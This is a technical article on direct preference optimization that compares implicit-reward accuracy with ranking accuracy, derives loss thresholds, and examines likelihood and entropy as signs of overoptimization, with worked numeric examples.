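The accuracy in a DPO log compares implicit rewards, which measure how far training has moved each answer's probability from the reference model's. But users read text sampled from the policy itself, so Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. They asked whether preference training teaches a model to rank answers as people do, and whether a model that ranks better also writes better.

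### Two accuracies that can disagree

In this invented pair, the reference model favors the rejected answer by 20 nats:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 |
| Log-probability, policy | −118 | −110 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as correct in the training log. The reward margin is 1.2, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.26. But the policy is still about 3,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one, so its likelihoods rank the pair in the wrong order.

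The two accuracies can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the reference model favors the chosen answer by 20 nats and training narrows the gap to 15, the implicit rewards are in the wrong order, but the policy's ranking is still right.

The software already calculates both log-probabilities for every pair, but Hugging Face's log records only their averages, so you can't tell from it how many pairs the policy ranks correctly.

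### How released models rank preference pairs

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on samples of 1,000 pairs from common preference datasets. These are the results for four well-known models before and after preference tuning (for Llama 2 and Gemma, "before" is the pretrained model):

| Model | Anthropic-HH | Stanford Human Preferences | Alpaca Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 46.2% → 46.5% | 23.5% → 23.4% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
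| Tülu 2 7B | 46.7% → 46.1% | 23.4% → 23.4% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 46.2% | 23.8% → 23.1% | 42.1% → 40.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 46.5% → 46.7% | 24.2% → 24.2% | 40.4% → 39.1% |

Tuning barely changed the rankings, and all the accuracies were below 50 percent. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the tuned models' accuracies to between 42 and 56 percent. One synthetic dataset was an exception, with accuracies of 75 to 95 percent for most models. On UltraFeedback, accuracies were only 1 to 4 percent, but a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves 4 percent of the time. The training data for many of the models is undocumented, so the table can't show how well they learned the pairs they trained on.

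A model can have low ranking accuracy and still usually write good answers. Suppose a policy gives a good, detailed answer 90 percent of the time, spread evenly over a million possible wordings, and otherwise writes "No." Each good wording then has a probability of about one in a million, while "No." has a probability of one in ten, so the policy ranks "No." above every good answer. People often choose the longer answer, and length lowers the probability of any particular text. Normalizing for length reduces this effect, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so the resulting accuracy describes a model that nobody can run. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, with or without normalization.

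### The loss a pair must reach

Released models differ in their training data, so Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B themselves, using DPO on Anthropic-HH with three random seeds each, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. If the reference model ranks 46 percent of pairs correctly, correcting a tenth of the rest raises accuracy by only about 5 points, and the policy also misranked some pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only when the model was overfitting, long after the validation loss had started to climb.

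A short theorem explains how the loss can fall so far without correcting the rankings. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favors the rejected answer: its log-probability for that answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Let $d$ be the number of nats by which the policy favors the chosen answer: its log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The theorem says that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

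$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

To prove this, we can write the margin as $m = \beta(d + c)$, which makes the loss on the pair $-\log\sigma(\beta(d+c))$. The ranking is correct exactly when $d \ge 0$, counting a tie as correct. The loss falls as $d$ rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, its value at $d = 0$.

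With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| $c$ | Margin needed | Loss needed | Slope of the loss at that point, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 1.3% |

In the invented pair above, $c$ is 20 and the loss of 0.26 is still twice the threshold. Training may never reach the threshold because, as the last column shows, a pair with $c = 50$ has almost no influence on the weights by the time its ranking is about to change.

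Lowering β raises the loss threshold for a correct ranking but doesn't reduce how much the log-probabilities must change. At β = 0.01, the loss on a pair with $c = 50$ only has to fall to 0.474, but the difference between the two log-probabilities still has to change by 50 nats.

IPO and SLiC can leave a pair ranked wrongly even when their loss is at its minimum. In their simplified forms, both losses reach zero at a margin of 1, which is a shift of 10 nats at β = 0.1. At zero loss, IPO therefore ranks every pair with $c$ above 10 wrongly, and SLiC stops correcting such a pair once its margin reaches 1. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the original IPO loss.

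Large values of $c$ are common because log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the log-ratio between chosen and rejected answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. If the values were normally distributed around zero, about a third of the pairs would have $c$ above 20 and a seventh above 50. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the highest $c$ were much longer than the easy ones.

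### Why the average loss says little about rankings

Every pair starts with the same loss, log 2, whether the reference model ranks it correctly or not. The average loss then shows how far the margins have moved, but the number of correct rankings depends on where each pair started. Take ten pairs at β = 0.1, with $c = -20$ for five of them and $c = 20$ for the other five. The reference model ranks half of them correctly. Two policies could look like this:

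| | Shift on the five correct pairs | Shift on the five wrong pairs | Average loss | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 15 nats | 15 nats | 0.20 | 50% |
| Second policy | 0 nats | 25 nats | 0.39 | 100% |

The first policy has about half the loss of the second, but it hasn't corrected any rankings. Its implicit-reward accuracy is still 100 percent because every margin is positive.

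The link between loss and ranking depends on how heavily the loss weights the reference model. Chen and colleagues tried a variant that multiplies $c$ by a factor γ, which is 1 in standard DPO. This changes the threshold to $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. With γ = 0, the reference model drops out and the threshold is 0.693 for every pair, so the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss is below 0.693.

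### Rankings that the ideal policy would also get wrong

A wrong ranking isn't always a failure of training. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen answer and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy that perfectly optimizes either DPO or RLHF satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

When three quarters of people prefer the chosen answer and β is 0.1, the second term is 11 nats. The ideal policy then corrects the ranking if $c$ is below 11. If $c$ is 20, the KL penalty outweighs the preference and the ranking stays wrong.

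Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate the best ranking accuracy that tuned models could have reached on Alpaca Farm, where four people had judged each pair. For Zephyr, the estimates ranged from 90 to 100 percent for β between 0.01 and 10, far above the measured 42 percent. At β = 10, however, even a unanimous vote adds only 0.69 nats under their assumptions. Zephyr's starting model ranked 41.5 percent of the pairs correctly, so reaching 90 percent would require about half of all pairs to have a $c$ between 0 and 0.69, which is implausible for whole answers. Four votes are also too few to estimate $\alpha$ well. They treat a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, although four out of four would be unsurprising if only 90 percent of people preferred that answer.

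Yang and colleagues applied the same formula to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and got a very different result, with the ideal policy ranking 45.5 percent of the pairs wrongly. Their estimate is probably too high. The average correction from the reward was only 0.20 nats, which at this β means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, people would then prefer the chosen answer 50.5 percent of the time, and the labels would be nearly random. More likely, the reward scores were not on the scale the formula assumes. The best achievable ranking accuracy is therefore still unknown, but it is unlikely to be 100 percent at ordinary values of β.

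Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the ideal policy ranks a pair wrongly. This conflicts with the formula above, which gives both methods the same optimum regardless of the ranking. The conflict comes from how the pairs are labeled. If each pair has a single label, as in most datasets, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy favors the chosen answer more. If many people label the same pair and some disagree, the loss is lowest at the ideal log-ratio.

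They call a policy undesirable on a pair if it has moved toward the chosen answer but still favors the rejected one. These are the pairs that implicit-reward accuracy counts as correct and ranking accuracy counts as wrong. To test whether they matter for output, the researchers deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from part of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs:

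| Share of data used to worsen the reference model | Pairs in which it favors the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% |

During training, the share of undesirable pairs rose at first and then fell, and many pairs stopped improving just short of a correct ranking. The win rates are less informative because they hardly differ, and the researchers report no DPO run from the original reference model judged by the same model, GPT-4.1. Training a model on rejected answers also makes its writing worse, so a low win rate after DPO need not be caused by wrong rankings.

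Another of their comparisons suggests that correcting the rankings isn't enough. They set $c$ to zero wherever it was positive, so that a loss below 0.693 would guarantee a correct ranking. Starting from the original model, the trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for their own method, which adds a margin to the loss. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* also uses the policy's ranking during training, by adding a penalty that applies only while the policy gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

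### When ranking accuracy and win rate move apart

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated text at checkpoints of a Pythia 2.8B run on Anthropic-HH. The policy answered 500 prompts from the training set, and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge compared its answers with the reference model's.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while the win rate fell. Training loss and test loss were both still falling then, so stopping when the test loss starts to rise, the usual remedy for overfitting, would have come too late. The win rate also rose and then fell in the 2024 summarization study by Rafailov and colleagues, but they compared it with implicit-reward accuracy instead of ranking accuracy.

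With 500 prompts, small differences between neighboring checkpoints could be due to chance, and the experiment covers only one model and one dataset. But it shows that even the accuracy of the policy's own rankings, which seems more closely related to generation than implicit-reward accuracy is, can improve while the output gets worse.

Chen and colleagues then trained nine models with γ between 0 and 2 for up to five epochs, and compared the best model for each value. For γ of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. This fits the idea that the two move together when the reference model has a strong influence, but the evidence comes from four models, all with a stronger reference term than standard DPO.

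The researchers suspect, but didn't directly test, that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training. Their results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the policy moves probability to text outside the stored pairs, a shift that neither accuracy measures.

### Drift measured as distance in weights

Chen and colleagues measured drift as the distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's, $\lVert\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert$. This is convenient because it needs only the two saved models, with no prompts or sampling. But the same distance can correspond to very different changes in the output.

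Suppose a model has two possible answers and two weights, which serve as the raw scores from which it computes their probabilities. Both scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5:

| New scores | Distance in weights | Probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.33 nats |

Raising both scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but moving them in opposite directions changes the policy considerably. A large network can also change in many directions, some of which hardly affect its output while others affect it strongly.

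Within one run, distance in weights may also measure little more than training time, since the weights tend to move away from their starting point as updates accumulate. A plot of win rate against distance would then look much like a plot of win rate against training steps. The experiment also has no KL estimates, so "near the reference model" can't be converted into nats or compared with the drift at which win rates peaked in other studies. Sampling answers from the same checkpoints would have provided those estimates.

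### A lower loss with a lower win rate

The experiment with Pythia does not show whether the mismatch comes from limited data, since the DPO loss covers only stored answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that the mismatch can occur even when data is not limited. They consider an online version of DPO in which each comparison pairs a fresh answer from the policy with one from the reference model, and they assume that the exact preference probabilities are known.

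Their example has one prompt and three answers. People prefer A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they then prefer A to C 93 percent of the time. With β = 1, two possible policies compare as follows:

| | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Probability of C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
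| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 69% | 71% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

To get the win rates, first compare each answer with a random answer from the reference model. A wins $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.93 = 87$ percent of the time. The same calculation gives 50 percent for B and 41 percent for C. Weighting these by each policy's probabilities gives

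$$\text{P: } 0.60 \times 0.87 + 0.07 \times 0.50 + 0.33 \times 0.41 \approx 0.69,$$
$$\text{Q: } 0.56 \times 0.87 + 0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.41 \approx 0.71.$$

Policy P has the lower loss, but Q has the higher win rate and has drifted slightly less. Q also ranks all three answers correctly, whereas P ranks C above B.

Q's loss is higher than P's mainly for two reasons. First, Q more often writes the same answer as the reference model, and a comparison between identical answers always has a loss of log 2, which is above the average for either policy. Second, the loss measures how well a policy's implicit rewards predict people's choices, including how confident the prediction is. People prefer B to C 60 percent of the time, but Q's implicit rewards predict 97 percent and P's predict 15 percent. P has the order wrong, but Q's overconfidence gives it the higher loss on this comparison,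 1.44 against 1.22. That overconfidence doesn't harm Q's output, because it comes from Q almost never writing the worst answer.

The differences here are small, but in a second example from the same paper, the win rates differ by 27 points. One policy has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C, and the other has 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. The first has a loss of 0.69 and a win rate of 51 percent, while the second has a loss of 0.86 and a win rate of 78 percent. The values printed in the paper are different and don't follow from its stated probabilities, but they lead to the same conclusion. The second policy's loss is higher than the reference model's, so a developer who selected by loss would reject it despite its much higher win rate.

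These examples describe policies that training might pass through on the way to the minimum. If the policy can represent any distribution and the data cover every answer, DPO still reaches the ideal policy of the RLHF objective at the exact minimum. Real training stops well before the minimum, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

They also found that a loss can help indicate the win rate if it includes the win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B by reinforcement learning to maximize several versions of the win rate, with a KL penalty. Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective, preference model and β, runs with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts. But training was unreliable, and the final win rates against the starting model ranged from 34 to 70 percent.

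### When the minimum itself is a worse policy

Even a policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss can be worse than the reference model if it can't represent the ideal distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves this with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 2.

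Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Each kind of preference pair can be fitted exactly, but only at a different value of θ:

| Pair | True difference in reward | Margin | θ that fits it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | $-1/(2\beta)$ |
| First and third | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | $1/\beta$ |
| Second and third | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | $-2/\beta$ |

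No θ fits all three, so the result depends on which pair is most common in the data. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers and β is 1. DPO then ends close to θ = 1, where the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best answer's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.09, and the expected reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85. But the loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.58, the lowest possible value given that people disagree about these answers. The loss on held-out pairs of the same kind would be the same, so it wouldn't reveal the drop in reward.

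If the three pairs are equally common instead, the same policy class ends at about θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 2.17.

RLHF with a correct reward model could not lower the expected reward here. The reference model has an expected reward of 2 with a KL of zero, so any policy that does at least as well on the RLHF objective must have an expected reward of 2 or more.

The paper proves this failure for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model, but the calculation above shows that it also happens at β = 1. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, so it can fit far more preferences at once, but it still can't set the probability of every possible answer independently. The example doesn't show how much reward a real model would lose this way.

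## Likelihood and token entropy as warning signs

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) treat the win rate as impossible to monitor during training, and found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss picked a worse checkpoint. A statistic that takes little compute and reveals declining quality would therefore be valuable. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the model's probabilities.

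They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs. The other was a private collection of over 100,000 pairs that included multilingual conversation, code, safety and tool use. They trained for one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. The margin in their hinge loss doesn't include the reference model. A separate term, whose weight they varied, discourages the model from making the chosen answer less likely than the reference model does.

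During training, the researchers tracked the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected validation answers. The policy also answered 433 prompts, and a reward model scored its answers and those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win probability is $\sigma(r_{\text{policy}} - r_{\text{competitor}})$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. A policy whose answers score 0.2 higher than a competitor's on every prompt has a win rate of 100 percent but a win probability of 55 percent.

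### Likelihood of the chosen answers

A higher likelihood of chosen answers did not reliably mean a higher win probability, and neither did a larger gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers. The best checkpoints were often in the middle of the range. In DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps, the win probability fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch on UltraFeedback. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) picked the checkpoint with the largest reward margin, and these results are a reason not to do so.

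A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with 24 percent less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26 percent less for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but here it removes over 40 percent of the variance the line leaves unexplained. The p-values that Shi and colleagues report for a related correlation imply about 97 and 49 data points. With that many independent points, an extra parameter would remove only 1 or 2 percent of that variance by chance. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, but the relation is probably curved.

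Likelihood was more informative about factual recall. On two sets of trivia questions, models that gave the chosen answers a higher likelihood scored better. Part of this trend came from the scoring, which counts extra words as errors. For a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100 percent, while a correct two-sentence answer scored 8.7 percent. But the trend was similar when GPT-4o judged correctness instead.

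*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) also found likelihood useful. It compared 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to picking checkpoints than the margin or accuracy. The task may explain why this differs from Shi and colleagues' result. An agent often has only one correct action, so making that action less likely does harm. A chat model can express a good answer in many ways, so the chosen response can lose probability to equally good ones.

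A fall in likelihood can also come from very few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examined the log-ratio of each token after training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Most values lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in an answer was typically around −10. Suppose one token in a 200-token answer has a log-ratio of −10 and the other 199 have 0.03 each. Training has made the answer about 56 times less likely, even though it made all but one of the tokens more likely. The average in a DPO log doesn't show this, so a developer who sees the likelihood fall should also look at the individual tokens.

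Im and colleagues also tested methods that keep the chosen answers likely. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on chosen answers | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP, which penalizes a fall in chosen likelihood | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
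| N-DPO, which holds the pair's total likelihood steady | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

Plain DPO beat both methods that raise the chosen likelihood. N-DPO did best, and on Llama it kept the chosen likelihood roughly constant. A falling likelihood therefore doesn't prove that the model was damaged, and it isn't required for improvement. The 4.1 percent result is so far below the starting model's that poor training settings may partly explain it.

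### When entropy turns from rising to falling

Since likelihood alone could not tell them when to stop, Shi and colleagues looked at how the model spreads probability over its next token. Entropy measures this spread. They calculated it over the ten most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

In this invented example, token A comes from the chosen answer, B is an alternative, and eight other tokens have a probability of 0.0125 each:

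| Stage of training | A | B | Log-probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 1.22 bits |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 1.67 bits |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.85 | −3.00 | 1.05 bits |

At first, as A loses its lead, the distribution becomes more even and the entropy rises. Shi and colleagues think this helps, because the model writes more varied text and copes better with new prompts. The entropy peaks when A and B are equally likely, then falls as the model concentrates on B and A keeps losing probability. They read this fall as a sign that the model is starting to favor irrelevant or nonsensical words. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy and the win probability often began to fall at about the same time. The number of distinct phrases across answers kept rising, so counting them would not have revealed the decline.

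*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a mechanism that could cause this turn. When DPO lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, the freed probability goes mostly to whatever was already most likely. The effect grows late in training, when rejected answers have become very unlikely.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens shows both phases. Suppose the tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 1.34 bits. One gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores then makes the rejected token less likely. If the rejected token is the most likely one, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 and 0.01, and the entropy rises to 1.46 bits. If it is the least likely one, they become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002, and the entropy falls to 1.15 bits. In the second case, the top token gains probability and the two middle tokens lose some,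 although only the fourth token was labelled as rejected.

### When the ten likeliest tokens lose probability

In the 7B hinge runs on UltraFeedback, by contrast, entropy kept rising even as the answers got worse, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank.

Suppose those ten tokens hold 99 percent of the probability at every position. A 200-token answer sampled from the full distribution then contains, on average, two tokens from outside the top ten. If the total falls to 95 percent, the average rises to ten. Shi and colleagues expect more random text as a result, including sudden switches between languages. But if all ten tokens lose probability in proportion, their relative shares stay the same, so entropy calculated from those shares does not change.

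However, the researchers' sampling method makes it doubtful that stray tokens caused the decline they measured. They used a temperature of 0.5 and sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together held at least 75 percent of the probability. Wherever the ten most likely tokens hold more than 75 percent, this rule excludes all other tokens. Stray tokens could therefore have affected the answers only at positions where the top ten's total was much lower. The shrinkage also did not recur on the private dataset at either model size, so the evidence for this signal comes from one small group of runs.

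### Thresholds and blind spots

Shi and colleagues call both signals reliable, but they validated them mainly by comparing training curves. The entropy pattern recurred in other runs. In some DPO and IPO runs with the 35B model on the private dataset, entropy and win probability both fell after 500 steps. In the 7B runs on that dataset, win probability improved when entropy rose again. But the researchers give no false alarm rate and did not test a stopping rule on new runs.

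They suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but don't propose a value. In the table above, a threshold of 1.2 bits would stop the run only after B was far ahead of A, and a threshold of 1.3 bits would stop it before it began. A drop from the run's own peak would be a better criterion, although noise can look like a peak. The scale is also unclear, because the paper gives the maximum entropy as 1 but its formula allows up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A threshold would probably also depend on the prompts and the tokenizer.

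*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flagged reinforcement learning runs whose entropy had fallen by more than half by step 150. Stopping a flagged run there instead of at step 400 saves 62.5 percent of the compute. Low entropy harms reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own samples and needs variety among them. Offline DPO does not sample, so the threshold may not apply to it. *DCPO* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also went worse when entropy was too high. *What Is Missing* (2026), which tracked entropy in DPO runs, concludes that only comparing the models' answers can show whether lower entropy helped.

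Another weakness is that Shi and colleagues used a single private reward model as the gold measure of when quality declined, with no human verdicts on the answers and no correction for length. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but this doesn't show that it scored outputs from overtrained policies accurately. The 433 prompts and the 7B model are private too, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly.

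The most serious limitation is that entropy, like the DPO loss, doesn't show which text has gained probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. A policy that fluently states false dates or flatters the user could therefore get worse without any unusual change in entropy or top-ten probability.

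### Checks against exact answers

On tasks with known answers, researchers can test such signals without a judge. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings. The loss combined a length-normalized form of DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Yuan fixed the analysis in advance and ran eight random seeds, two of which had served as pilots. Three tasks tested the model before and after training:

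| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Pick one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The likelihoods fell in the same order as the accuracies, but they were a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. The correct label lost only 1.4 times as much log-probability per token as the correct tool call, while label accuracy fell more than eight times as much as tool-call accuracy. The usual training log would not have helped, because the average chosen reward stayed close to zero, as expected with the added fine-tuning term, and the margin grew almost identically on held-out and training pairs.

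A margin threshold would not have transferred even between two versions of this model. The final margin averaged 7.1 on the compressed 4-bit model that Yuan used for training, but 3.0 on the uncompressed model with the same trained adapters.

Checking the format of the answers is another easy test, but it can be misleading. In the labelling task, the share of answers that were not valid labels rose from almost zero to 20 percent partway through training, then fell to 11 percent. Meanwhile, the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15 to 26 percent. A developer who checked only the format would have seen a recovery while the model's choices were getting worse. Exact matching can also make a model look worse than it is. On the extraction task, it gave an accuracy of 62 percent midway through training, which rose to 99 percent once Yuan treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

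Yuan's experiment covers one small model, synthetic preference pairs and three narrow tasks. Developers can also measure the likelihood of a correct answer only when they already know that answer, and then it is usually simpler to generate answers and count the errors.

The probability of stopping is easier to measure on open-ended answers. *TD-DPO* (2026) tracked the probability of the end-of-text token just after a reference answer ends. It was consistently lower after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning, and more DPO answers lacked a strong signal to stop. A developer can measure this without a judge and may catch a model that has started to ramble, but an answer that ends on time can still be wrong.
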